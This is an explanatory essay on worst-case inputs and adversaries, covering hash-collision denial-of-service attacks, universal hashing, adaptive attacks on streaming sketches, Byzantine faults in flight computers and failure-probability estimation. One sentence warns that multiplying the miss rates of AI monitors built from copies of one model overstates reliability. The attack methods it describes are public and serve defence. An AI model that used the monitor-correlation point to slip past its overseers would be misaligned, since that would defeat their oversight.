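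This average is correct, but it hides the danger because it gives every ordering the same weight. Under that assumption, a sorted list of just 20 items has a probability of about one in $2.4\times10^{18}$. Real programs routinely sort lists that are already in order, such as a log written in time order or a customer file that someone sorted yesterday.

Which inputs are bad also depends on the algorithm. Insertion sort moves each item back past any larger ones before it, while merge sort repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones. Roughgarden points out that insertion sort is faster than merge sort on sorted lists but slower on many others. The table gives approximate numbers of comparisons for a million distinct items.

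| Method | Already sorted | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 1 million | 250 billion | 500 billion |
| Quicksort, first item as pivot | 500 billion | 25 million | 500 billion |
| Merge sort | 10 million | 19 million | 19 million |
| Quicksort, random pivot | 25 million (expected) | 25 million (expected) | 25 million (expected) |

Someone who uses merge sort doesn't need to know anything about the lists. Picking pivots at random, as in the last row, gives almost the same result. The calculation for random lists only required that each item in a range be equally likely to become a pivot first, and random picks make that true of every list, sorted or not. The program can still pick bad pivots by chance, but no list makes this more likely.

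### Collisions on purpose

A hash table stores items so that a program can find any of them almost immediately. A hash function turns each item, such as a name, into a number that determines which of the table's buckets the item goes into. Two items collide if they go into the same bucket. In a common design, each bucket holds a list of its items, called a chain, and a program that adds an item first searches the chain for a duplicate. Chains are short if the items spread out evenly. If all $n$ items go into one bucket, the program makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, as quicksort does on a sorted list.

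In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) deliberately constructed inputs that all land in the same hash bucket. They note that $n$ random items would do this in a table of $b$ buckets with probability $(1/b)^{n-1}$, which is $10^{-198}$ for 100 items and 100 buckets.

The hash function in version 5.6.1 of the programming language Perl read text one character at a time, updating a 32-bit number as it went. In half an hour on a 450 MHz computer, Crosby and Wallach found 46 eight-letter strings that returned this number to its starting value of zero. Any sequence of such strings also ends at zero, so joining them in threes gave $46^3=97{,}336$ strings with the same hash. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds to load about 90,000 of them, while version 5.8.0, which had a different hash function, took under two seconds. Version 5.8.0 took 6,838 seconds to load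 strings built to attack it, which version 5.6.1 loaded in under two seconds.

They also attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders. Bro took 44.5 minutes of processor time to handle 64,000 hostile packets, compared with 0.86 minutes for random ones. In a live test at 16 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem, one version of the attack made Bro drop 71% of its incoming packets. The web cache Squid slowed down much less, taking 14.57 minutes instead of 10.55 to load about 143,000 addresses.

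The damage depended on how many colliding items an attacker could get into the table. The Apache web server accepted at most 100 header fields per request by default, too few for quadratic time to matter. Other programs were protected only because their inputs were short, and Crosby and Wallach warned that the longer addresses of IPv6, the next internet protocol, would give attackers more room. A developer could have relied on short addresses for protection only until the program had to handle IPv6.

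Reading the code would have revealed the weakness, though even extensive testing on ordinary traffic would not, because the hash functions were public and fixed. Textbooks already described both the worst case and a remedy.

### Moving the randomness into the algorithm

The remedy is universal hashing, which Carter and Wegman introduced in 1979. The program picks its hash function at random from a family in which any two different items collide with probability at most $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of buckets. One such family takes $M$ to be a prime number and splits each item into pieces $x_1,\dots,x_k$, each a number below $M$. The program draws random multipliers $a_1,\dots,a_k$ when it starts and computes

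$$h(x)=a_1x_1+\dots+a_kx_k \bmod M.$$

Two different items differ in at least one piece, say piece $j$. For any choice of the other multipliers, exactly one of the $M$ possible values of $a_j$ makes the items collide, so they collide with probability $1/M$.

There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of items, so the expected number of colliding pairs is at most $n(n-1)/(2M)$. For 90,000 strings and 100,003 buckets, that is about 40,000, compared with 4 billion when all the strings collide. The bound holds for every oblivious input, meaning any strings chosen without knowledge of the multipliers, even if they were chosen maliciously. The developer no longer has to argue about what the data look like, only that the multipliers are random and secret.

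Even in 2003, this protection slowed hashing only modestly. On data too large for the processor's cache, Crosby and Wallach's fastest universal hash function processed 33 megabytes per second, compared with 50 for a crude function with no protection.

A bound on the total number of collisions still allows one very long chain. *Why Simple Hash Functions Work* (Chung, Mitzenmacher and Vadhan, 2013) cites a result of Noga Alon and colleagues about one universal family. An adversary can choose $T$ items for a table with $T$ buckets so that, whichever function the program draws from the family, some bucket receives at least $\sqrt T$ of them. With $T=2^{20}$, about a million, that is a chain of at least 1,024 items, whereas the longest chain under a truly random function would typically have eight or nine. The universal bound allows about 524,000 colliding pairs in this table, and a single chain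 of 1,024 items contains 523,776. A developer who needs every lookup to be fast, not just the average one, needs a stronger guarantee.

### How much randomness the data supply

In practice, simple universal hash functions usually perform as well as truly random ones, which would take far too much memory to store. Mitzenmacher and Vadhan (2007), in an earlier paper also called *Why Simple Hash Functions Work*, attributed this to randomness in the data. Their model lies between the worst and average cases. Items may be far from uniform and depend on one another, as long as each new item is hard enough to predict from the earlier ones.

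Chung and colleagues measure unpredictability by Rényi entropy. If $p$ is the probability that two independent draws of the next item would be identical, given the same history, the entropy is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. For $T$ items and about as many buckets, they prove that a universal function performs essentially like a random one in a table with chains if each item has about $2\log_2 T$ bits of entropy. Tables with linear probing, where a colliding item goes into the next free bucket, need about $3\log_2 T$ bits per item. For a million items, that is about 40 bits with chains and 60 with linear probing.

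This entropy is difficult to measure because the theorem is about how predictable each item is given everything before it, and a long history occurs only once, so there is no second draw to compare. If the items were independent draws from one distribution, an analyst could count repeats. The first repeat should appear after roughly 1.5 million items with 40 bits of entropy, and after roughly 1.5 billion with 60 bits. Without independence, a lack of repeats doesn't show that the entropy is high. The numbers from 1 to a billion, in order, contain no repeats, but each is predictable from the one before, so their entropy in this sense is zero. If a model predicts the next item well, the entropy is low, but poor predictions don't show that it is high, because the model may just be bad.

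It is easier to show that data have too little entropy. An item that is $b$ bits long can't have more than $b$ bits of entropy. Addresses in the older internet protocol, IPv4, are 32 bits long, so a table of a million of them can't meet the 40-bit condition. Customer numbers between one million and two million have at most 20 bits of entropy each. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so such tables may still work well. But Chung and colleagues cite experiments in which universal hash functions did badly with linear probing when the items were packed densely into an interval, as customer numbers often are.

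The entropy result is a good explanation of why simple hash functions have worked so well in practice. But it is a weaker basis for a guarantee than the bound on colliding pairs, which holds for any data chosen without knowledge of the multipliers.

### A table that produced its own worst case

The standard hash table in the programming language Rust used SipHash, a hash function with a secret random key, to prevent collision attacks by keeping outsiders from working out which items would collide. On 14 September 2016 the programmer Veedrac filed a bug report, *Exposure of HashMap iteration order allows for O(n²) blowup*, which showed that merging two tables could take quadratic time even without an attacker.

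*rust hash iteration reinsertion*, a post on the blog Accidentally Quadratic, traced the cause. Rust used a form of linear probing and doubled a table's size once it was 90% full. Looping over a table visited the buckets from first to last, so the items came out roughly in hash order. The second table used the same hash key, so it put them in the same order.

Suppose a program copies a table with two million buckets, 70% of them full, into a table with one million. Items from the first million buckets go to the same positions in the new table and fill 70% of it. Items from the second million then start again at the beginning, and each moves along to the next empty bucket. The item after it belongs only a little further on, so it has to pass all the buckets that have just filled up. The block of full buckets grows faster than the copying loop advances. By the time the new table is 90% full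 and doubles in size, each insertion passes about 380,000 full buckets. The last 200,000 insertions before that take about 38 billion steps in total. Starting with both tables twice as large would quadruple that total.

Veedrac's merge took 0.4 seconds when the second table's items were shuffled first and 40 seconds when they weren't. Both runs used the same items with the same hashes, but the unshuffled order came from the first table, which had produced it using the key that was supposed to be independent of the input. An attacker could exploit this without learning the key. If a web service returned a user's data in the table's order, the user could send back the first and third quarters of the list, and processing them would take 200 seconds instead of 0.1.

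Rust's developers fixed the problem by giving each table its own key. An earlier version had varied the key between tables, but the developers removed this feature because they saw no attack that it prevented. They had considered input from outsiders but overlooked data passed from one part of a program to another. Timing the copying of tables of a few different sizes would have exposed the fault. The developers of Apple's language Swift recorded the same fault in *Hash-Dependent Iteration Order Produces Quadratic Behaviour in Dictionary/Set*.

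The protection is also easy to switch off. Some Rust programmers replace the random function with a fixed one to get the same order on every run. One reported that rebuilding a table of ten million numbers with the fixed function took about five times as long as with the random one. The documentation of hashbrown, the library behind Rust's current table, warns that its faster default function will typically not protect against attacks.

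### When answers shape later inputs

A program's output can also reveal its random choices when it repeatedly answers questions about changing data. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for streaming algorithms, which summarize data too large to store.

Suppose a company wants to know how unevenly visits are spread over a billion web pages. If page $i$ has $x_i$ visits, one measure is the sum of squares $\sum_i x_i^2$, but keeping a billion counts takes a lot of memory. The AMS sketch, named after Alon, Matias and Szegedy, gives each page a random sign $s_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and keeps only the total $C=\sum_i s_ix_i$. Squaring it gives

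$$C^2=\sum_i x_i^2+\sum_{i\ne j}s_is_jx_ix_j.$$

If the visits don't depend on the signs, the second sum is zero on average, so $C^2$ is correct on average. Averaging $C^2$ over many counters, each with its own signs, makes the estimate accurate with high probability on any stream fixed in advance.

A user who sees the estimate after every change can make it badly wrong. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a simple method. The user adds a visit to a new page, keeps it if the estimate rises enough, and otherwise removes it. With a single counter, the estimate rises only if the page's sign matches the sign of $C$. After trying 1,000 pages, the user has kept about 500, all with the same sign. The true sum of squares is about 500, but the estimate is about $500^2=250{,}000$.

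Using more counters delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that an adversary who only adds items can, with 99% probability, push the estimate more than 50% away from the true value, using a number of additions proportional to the number of counters.

The user need not intend any harm. An engineer who wanted to even out the traffic might try many changes and keep those that lowered the estimate. This would tend to select changes that cancelled out in $C$, so the estimate could approach zero while the traffic remained uneven. Woodruff and Zhou give other examples of feedback without malicious intent, such as a database user who refines each query after seeing the last answer and a recommendation system that learns from choices its own suggestions influenced. A developer who claims that inputs are oblivious should therefore check every way an output can affect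 a later input, including routes inside the system.

### The price of the repair

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues' main repair is sketch switching. The program runs many copies of the sketch, each with its own random signs, and publishes an answer from only one. It repeats that answer until the next copy's estimate differs from it by more than half the permitted error. Then it publishes that estimate and uses another copy for the next comparison. Repeating an old answer reveals little about the signs, and the program stops using each copy soon after publishing its estimate.

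The number of copies depends on how many times the true value can change by a noticeable amount, which Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call the flip number. Their basic proof allows for one copy each time the value changes by an eighth of the permitted error. If the sum of squares only grows, from one to a trillion, and the answer must stay within 10%, the proof requires about 2,200 copies. An optimized version needs only about $\tfrac1\varepsilon\log\tfrac1\varepsilon$ times the memory of the ordinary sketch, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted relative error, and later methods removed most of the remaining overhead. A deterministic algorithm would have no random choices to reveal, but its memory would have to grow in proportion to the number of pages.

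Deletions make the problem much harder, because the value can then rise and fall at every step, which uses up the supply of copies. A linear sketch, one that stores only fixed weighted sums as AMS does, needs about as many sums as there are pages to withstand adaptive inputs. Researchers widely conjectured that every other method would need a similar amount of memory. In February 2026, *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues) disproved this for the sum of squares with an algorithm whose memory grows only as a power of $\log n$ for $n$ pages. The algorithm draws new random signs partway through the stream, because an adversary can eventually work out signs that were all chosen at the start. By July, *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues) had extended the result to other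 statistics, including the number of distinct pages visited.

The memory required also depends on who chooses the inputs. *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (2025) assumes an adversary who can carry only $k$ bits of information from one step to the next, and gives an algorithm whose memory grows as $2^k$. That is practical when the adversary is a simple feedback loop with a few bits of memory, but not when it is a person who can take notes. A stronger adversary might read the sketch's random signs directly. Woodruff and Zhou report that no algorithm can then estimate the sum of squares to within a constant factor using much less memory than the data occupy, unless the adversary's computing power is limited.

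## Flight computers: worst-case faults without an attacker

Aircraft and spacecraft carry several computers that do the same job, so that one can fail without endangering the flight. This works well against a crash fault, in which a component stops and the others carry on, but less well when a faulty component sends an altitude of 1,000 feet to one computer and 3,000 feet to another. This is a Byzantine fault, which *Murphy Was an Optimist* (Driscoll, 2010) defines as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which Byzantine generals try to agree on a plan by messenger although some may be traitors.

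Lamport and his co-authors allow faulty components to do anything, including act together in the most damaging way, even though hardware faults are not deliberate. Their result is therefore a worst-case guarantee that limits only the number of faulty components, $f$, and not their behavior.

### Why three computers are not enough

Suppose computer A must pass a sensor reading, either 0 or 1, to computers B and C. If A is sound, every sound receiver must adopt the value A sent. Even if A is faulty, all sound receivers must adopt the same value. B and C can tell each other what A sent them. The table gives three situations, each with one faulty computer.

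| Faulty computer | A sends B | A sends C | C reports to B | B reports to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When C is faulty, B receives a 1 from A and a report of 0 from C, and must adopt 1 because A is sound. When A is faulty, B receives the same messages, so it also adopts 1. By the same reasoning, C adopts 0 when B is faulty, and therefore also when A is faulty. A faulty A therefore leaves B and C with different values, though both are sound. Further rounds of messages don't help, because a faulty C can keep sending whatever a sound C would send if A were faulty.

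A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. Each receiver takes the majority of the value it got from A and the two values the other receivers report. If A sends 1, 1 and 0, all three receivers have two 1s and a 0, so they adopt 1. If a receiver is faulty instead, each of the other two still gets the correct value from A and from the other working receiver, and these two values outvote the faulty report.

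In general, tolerating $f$ Byzantine faults requires at least $3f+1$ components, so tolerating two faults requires seven. If $3f$ components were enough, three computers could each simulate $f$ of them. One faulty computer would then cause at most $f$ faulty components, which the system would tolerate. Three computers could therefore tolerate one fault, which the table rules out.

Signed messages reduce the number of computers needed to tolerate one fault to three. If B can detect any alteration to a message from A, a faulty C can't convince B that A sent a 0 when it sent a 1. If A is faulty, it can still sign both values, but B and C will discover this when they exchange messages, and both can fall back on the same default.

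### A cracked diode

The Space Shuttle had four main computers, enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault. But the software managing them was not designed to handle such a fault correctly, according to NASA's *Test Stories*, an engineers' account of systems whose parts disagreed.

At 12:12 GMT on 13 May 2008, crews were loading fuel for mission STS-124 when computer 4 received data that didn't match what the other three had. The data came from FA2, a unit that gathers readings and sends them to all four computers over a shared cable. The software voted computer 4 out, as designed, and three seconds later the same thing happened to computer 2. According to processing notes reported in *STS-124* (Bergin, 2008), engineers then powered down both computers and read a status register in FA2, after which computer 3 disagreed with computer 1. They ran computer 1 alone to collect more data, then powered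 down the vehicle and replaced FA2. By the end, no two computers had agreed, although all four were in working order.

The fault was a crack through a diode in FA2. The gap turned the diode into a capacitor, a part that charges gradually, so the first bits of each message came out too weak. A receiver registers a bit only if the voltage passes a threshold, which varies with manufacturing, temperature and power supply. Computer 4 apparently had the least sensitive receiver and lost bits first. As the crack widened, computer 2 began to lose them too. FA2 repeated the bad messages 25 times a second.

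The voting software made the problem worse by removing healthy computers because of a faulty unit that had no vote. Driscoll concludes that no amount of redundancy is enough without Byzantine fault tolerance, and doubts that switching to the shuttle's separate backup computer would have helped.

More than 25 years earlier, a technician had fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a shuttle data cable in a laboratory. Signals reflected off them and formed a standing wave, strong at some points of the cable and weak at others, and the four computers split two against two. In an experiment on TTP/C, a network for cars and aircraft, researchers bombarded a controller chip with heavy ions. Some hits upset the chip's timer, so it transmitted slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted the message, chips with slow clocks rejected it, and the network broke into groups that did not communicate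 with each other. NASA reports several system failures of this kind in many thousands of runs, although nobody had aimed the radiation at the timer.

In *A real-world Byzantine failure*, Driscoll (2021) identified another such failure in the landing of an Airbus A330 at Taipei. Each of the aircraft's three primary flight control computers had two channels that were supposed to agree. The channels were slightly out of step and read different values of the same inputs, which shut down all three computers. The aircraft lost its thrust reversers, spoilers and automatic brakes and stopped 30 feet from the end of the runway. The investigators' report treated the event as a new edge case, but a colleague of Driscoll's found an earlier Byzantine failure among the same components. The people who reported that earlier failure had not recognized it as Byzantine.

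These reports show that Byzantine faults happen in real hardware, but not how often, because nobody has counted the flights on which one could have occurred and engineers evidently miss some of the faults.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's Computer*, distinguish Murphy's computer, which most engineers program and where things go wrong by chance, from Satan's computer, which designers of security protocols program. Satan's computer is a network whose owner can alter any message and will give subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

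One of their examples is a three-message protocol that Needham had published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Nobody noticed its flaw for 17 years. Alice sends Bob a random number and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob replies with her number and a random one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice sends Bob's number back, which is supposed to prove that he is dealing with her. But if Alice opens a session with Charlie, who is dishonest, he can re-encrypt her opening message for Bob and pass Bob's reply to her unread. She decrypts it and returns Bob's number to Charlie, who can then pose as Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing two grandmasters at postal chess by relaying each one's moves to the other.

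Chance would almost never produce this failure. If Bob's number is 64 bits long, a random guess is right about once in $1.8\times10^{19}$ attempts, so at a million guesses a second a success would take nearly 600,000 years on average. The shuttle failure, by contrast, needed only one thing to go wrong, and Driscoll notes that a crack is among the most probable physical failures. If receivers have different thresholds, a gradually fading signal will for a time register with some of them and not others. Driscoll calls this a sliding failure and warns that it makes Byzantine behaviour more likely than one would expect.

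So a failure's severity or strangeness is a poor indicator of whether it can happen by chance. That depends on how many independent things have to go wrong, how precisely, and how many opportunities there are. A failure that follows from one part drifting out of specification will eventually happen by chance, but one that requires 64 particular bits has to be found by a person or a search process.

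Protection against an attacker therefore also helps against accidental faults, as Anderson and Needham suggest. A system that withstands any behaviour by one component also withstands a cracked diode in that component, even if no designer imagined that fault. But a system that withstands accidental faults may still fail against an attacker. Decades of reliable service on a network of honest users would not have exposed the flaw in Needham's protocol.

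The extra protection requires more hardware and message traffic, and designers don't always include it. Driscoll says that the cockpit system of the Boeing 777, which he helped design, has full Byzantine coverage. The designers of the plane's flight controls learned of the problem when they no longer had enough spare network capacity for a full exchange of messages, so they settled for a mechanism similar to signed messages, whose coverage is harder to prove.

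### Three billion hours without a failure

The theorem about $3f+1$ components doesn't give the probability that more than $f$ will fail, so even this worst-case guarantee needs a probabilistic argument. In civil aviation, the usual target for a failure that could destroy the aircraft is less than one in a billion per hour of flight. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from allowing at most one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together and dividing that limit among about 100 failure conditions that could each cause an accident.

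Testing can't confirm a rate that low. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $N$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^N=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. To get an upper bound of one failure in a billion hours, the test has to run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

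A designer's experience falls even further short. Driscoll estimates that a designer halfway through a 40-year career has spent under 5,000 hours working hands-on with real systems. If the designer has seen no failures in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 1,700 hours. A designer who dismisses a failure as not credible may have no better evidence than this bound.

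However, the bound is not an estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such figures in later decisions to be cautious can backfire. Suppose a new operation has caused no deaths in 30 patients and the standard one has caused 200 in 10,000. Treating the upper bound of 10% as the new operation's death rate would make it look five times as dangerous as the standard one, on almost no evidence.

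Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied similar reasoning to flight software. Software errors are present from the start rather than caused by wear, and a failure occurs when the aircraft's sensors happen to supply an input that triggers one. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the expected wait for a single failure is over a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years.

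Engineers might also try to extrapolate from the errors they find and fix. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The exception is a program that runs rarely but can be tested quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Flight control software doesn't fit this exception because it handles ten or more inputs a second.

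Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by a Bayesian route. Someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, and then watches a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing, should put the chance of its surviving another $t$ hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A thousand hours of testing without a failure give only an even chance of a thousand more. Showing that the probability of failure in the next hour is one in a billion would require a billion failure-free hours, unless the observer had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

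Testing a routine on every possible input can still miss a fault whose effects depend on where code sits in memory. Driscoll describes a program in which engineers had tested two routines, A and C, on every combination of input and internal state. After a trivial change to A, a third routine, B, began to misbehave. The cause was C, which nobody had touched. C had always been writing to a memory location 4,095 words away from the intended one, and the change to A had shifted B so that these writes now landed on one of B's instructions.

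### When small probabilities don't multiply

Engineers can't directly measure a failure probability as small as one in a billion, so they calculate it from larger probabilities that they can measure. Suppose three versions of a program vote on every output, and each is wrong once in a million executions. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same execution is about $3p^2=3\times10^{-12}$. At one execution a second, that is about one in 100 million per hour. If the versions always made the same errors, voting would not help, and the chance of failure would be about one in 280 per hour.

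Butler and Finelli show that it would be hard to tell which figure is closer to the truth. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions fail independently, and claim that the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

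Separately written programs have not failed independently in cases where joint failures are common enough to count. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who work apart can still make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption, though not a provable one, for physical faults in computers with separate housings and power supplies.

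Physical separation can fail as well. Driscoll describes a military system with three redundant trays of electronics in one bullet-proof enclosure. A capacitor in one tray exploded, and fragments of its casing went through the other two. To see what such a common cause does to the arithmetic, suppose each tray has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the trays are independent, all three fail together with probability $10^{-12}$. If one tray failure in 1,000 destroys the others, the probability is about

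$$3\times10^{-4}\times10^{-3}=3\times10^{-7},$$

which is 300,000 times higher. Adding a fourth tray would lower the first figure to $10^{-16}$ but raise the second to $4\times10^{-7}$, because there would be one more capacitor to explode. An AI developer who multiplies the miss rates of several monitors makes the same assumption as the designer of the trays, and it is especially doubtful if the monitors are copies of one model.

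### Arguing from the design

Aviation regulators accept that the evidence has to come largely from the design. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* lists principles for keeping failures from becoming catastrophes, including building parts to a high standard, providing backups, isolating systems so that one failure doesn't cause another, and using parts reliable enough that several are unlikely to fail on the same flight. It warns that any one of these is seldom adequate alone. It also tells designers to assume that any single component will fail, however improbable, and to make sure the aircraft can still land. In effect, the guidance sets a worst-case requirement for single failures and a probabilistic one for combinations. The current version, *AC 25.1309-1B*, still has engineers calculate an average probability per flight hour, and includes a section on justifying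 the assumptions and data behind it.

Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should choose a design partly for how easily they can analyse it, with few interacting components and simple interactions. NASA goes further on a page about life-critical software. It argues that developers must use formal methods, which establish properties of a design by mathematical proof, because testing can't demonstrate a failure probability as low as one in a billion.

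Proofs can also be wrong, especially in this field. *NASA Contractor Report 4527* found a flaw in a published algorithm for reaching agreement despite Byzantine faults. The researchers then devised a repair, proved it correct by hand, and found that it was also wrong. They arrived at a correct algorithm only by using a program that checked each step of the proof. Even a checked proof covers only the faults its assumptions allow for, and one that assumed faulty components just stop sending messages would not have covered the cracked diode.

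## Online prediction: an adversary with limited precision

The proofs about flight computers assume that only a limited number of parts fail, but that those parts can do anything. Another way to limit an adversary is to restrict how precisely it can choose an input. Theorists have studied this most thoroughly in online prediction, where a program called the learner receives inputs one at a time and predicts a label for each before seeing the correct one.

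The standard example is learning a threshold. Suppose a type of component fails above some unknown temperature $\theta$, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each round the learner receives a temperature, predicts whether a component will survive it, and then sees whether it did. After a few rounds, the learner knows that $\theta$ lies between the highest temperature that a component survived and the lowest at which one failed. Only a temperature inside this gap can cause a mistake.

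If the temperatures are random and uniform, the expected length of the gap in round $t$ is at most $2/t$. A learner that guesses the middle of the gap makes a mistake only when the next temperature falls between that guess and the true $\theta$, which has probability at most $1/t$. Over $T$ rounds, the expected number of mistakes is therefore at most $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1T$, which is under 15 for a million rounds.

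An adversary can instead pick the midpoint of the gap every time and announce the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. If the learner predicts survival at 0.5, the adversary announces a failure and moves on to 0.25. The learner is wrong in every round, yet some threshold always fits all the labels so far, so the regret equals the number of rounds. Randomizing the predictions helps only a little, because an adversary who picks labels by coin toss still makes the learner wrong half the time. The adversary can keep this up forever because the unit interval can always be halved again, whereas the same halving found the failing input among a million in 20 queries and had to stop when one input remained.

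### Two measures of difficulty

Two numbers describe how hard a class of rules is to learn. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single point either way, but not two points in every way, because no threshold makes components fail at the lower temperature and survive the higher one.

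The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of consecutive mistakes an adversary can force while some rule still fits all the labels. It is about $\log_2 n$ for thresholds on $n$ possible temperatures and infinite for thresholds on the whole interval.

With independent random inputs, the best achievable regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Against an unrestricted adversary, the Littlestone dimension replaces $d$. These bounds grow faster than the 15 mistakes above because they allow labels that fit no rule. Many natural classes, like thresholds, have a small VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so they are easy to learn from random data but impossible to learn against an unrestricted adversary.

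### Capping the adversary's aim

In *Online Learning* (2011), Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari showed that thresholds become learnable again if random noise perturbs the adversary's points. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, used a more general restriction. In each round the adversary sees all earlier points, labels and predictions, and then chooses a probability distribution $p_t$ from which chance draws the next point. For some reference distribution $\mu$, every set of inputs $A$ must satisfy

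$$p_t(A)\le M\,\mu(A).$$

The number $M$ is the density-ratio cap. If $M=1$, the adversary must use $\mu$ itself, and as $M$ grows it can aim more precisely. The papers write $1/\sigma$ for $M$ and call such an adversary $\sigma$-smooth. This $\sigma$ is not the standard deviation of the noise in the simplex results, although Gaussian noise on a linear program also limits how precisely an adversary can aim. An adversary that selects the best of $n$ random samples is limited in the same way, with $M$ at most $n$.

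With a uniform reference and $M=100$, the adversary can at best spread its choice evenly over a set of total length 0.01. It can halve the gap as before while the gap is longer than 0.01. Once the gap's length $g$ is below 0.01, a point lands inside it with probability at most $100g$.

This is enough to bound the number of mistakes when the labels fit some threshold. If the learner always places $\theta$ in the middle of the gap, each mistake at least halves the gap, so after at most $\log_2(MT)+1$ mistakes the gap is shorter than $1/(MT)$. From then on, the chance of a mistake in each round is below $1/T$, which adds at most one expected mistake. For $M=100$ and a million rounds, the expected total is at most 28, whereas an adversary with unlimited precision could cause a million mistakes.

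### The general bound and its proof

For any class of VC dimension $d$, and for arbitrary labels, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty prove that some learner has expected regret of at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{Td\,\ln\frac{TM}{d}}+d\,\ln\frac{TM}{d}\right),$$

which is of order $\sqrt{Td\log M}$ up to logarithmic factors.

The learner first replaces the infinite class with a finite cover. For thresholds, an evenly spaced grid works. In general, $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ rules are enough to ensure that every rule in the class disagrees with some rule in the cover on a set of reference probability at most $\varepsilon$. The learner then runs Hedge, a standard algorithm that picks a rule at random by weight in each round and lowers a rule's weight each time that rule errs. The learner's regret against the best rule in the cover is of order $\sqrt{Td\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$.

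The stand-ins also add some error. For any rule fixed in advance, the probability that the adversary's point lands where the rule and its stand-in disagree is at most $M\varepsilon$ per round. But regret is measured against whichever rule turns out best, and an adaptive adversary might gradually steer its points towards those where one particular rule and its stand-in disagree.

Haghtalab and colleagues handle this with a coupling, which generates two random processes together. In each round they draw $k$ independent points from $\mu$. In the simplest case, the adversary's distribution is uniform on a set $S$ that has probability $1/M$ under $\mu$, and they pick the adversary's point at random from those of the $k$ points that fall in $S$. The chance that none of them falls in $S$ is $(1-1/M)^k$, or about one in 23,000 for $M=100$ and $k=1{,}000$. Every other permitted distribution is a mixture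 of uniform distributions on sets at least as probable under $\mu$ as $S$.

With a suitable $k$, all $T$ of the adversary's points therefore almost certainly lie within a pool of $kT$ independent points. Extra points can only add disagreements, so the standard bound for independent points also applies to the adversary's points. Setting $\varepsilon$ to roughly $d/(MT)$ then gives the result.

The factor $\log M$ is unavoidable. An adversary can divide the interval into $M$ equal windows and treat each as a single point, because the uniform distribution on a window satisfies the cap. It can then run the halving attack on the windows for $\log_2 M$ rounds.

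### What a given cap is worth

The regret bound is not very sensitive to $M$. Raising $M$ from 1,000 to a million multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. A system that doesn't learn is much more sensitive to $M$, because selection can raise its error rate from $\varepsilon$ to $M\varepsilon$.

The difference is greatest when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose noise spreads each of 100 pixel values independently and evenly over a tenth of its range. Then $M$ is $10^{100}$ relative to uniform images. Its natural logarithm is about 230, so a learner's regret bound is about 15 times the one for random data. But for a fixed classifier that errs on one image in a billion, $M\varepsilon$ is far above 1, so the cap guarantees nothing.

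Testing can refute a cap but can't establish one, because the cap has to hold for every set of inputs, including sets too rare to show up in a sample. Suppose the inputs are 64-bit numbers, all equally likely under $\mu$, and a developer claims that $M$ is at most 1,000. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing any number twice among a million inputs is less than one in 30,000. A single repeat would be strong evidence that the selector can aim more precisely than the developer claims. Evidence that a cap holds has to come from whatever limits the selector, such as a known source of noise.

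### Limited computing power and an unknown reference

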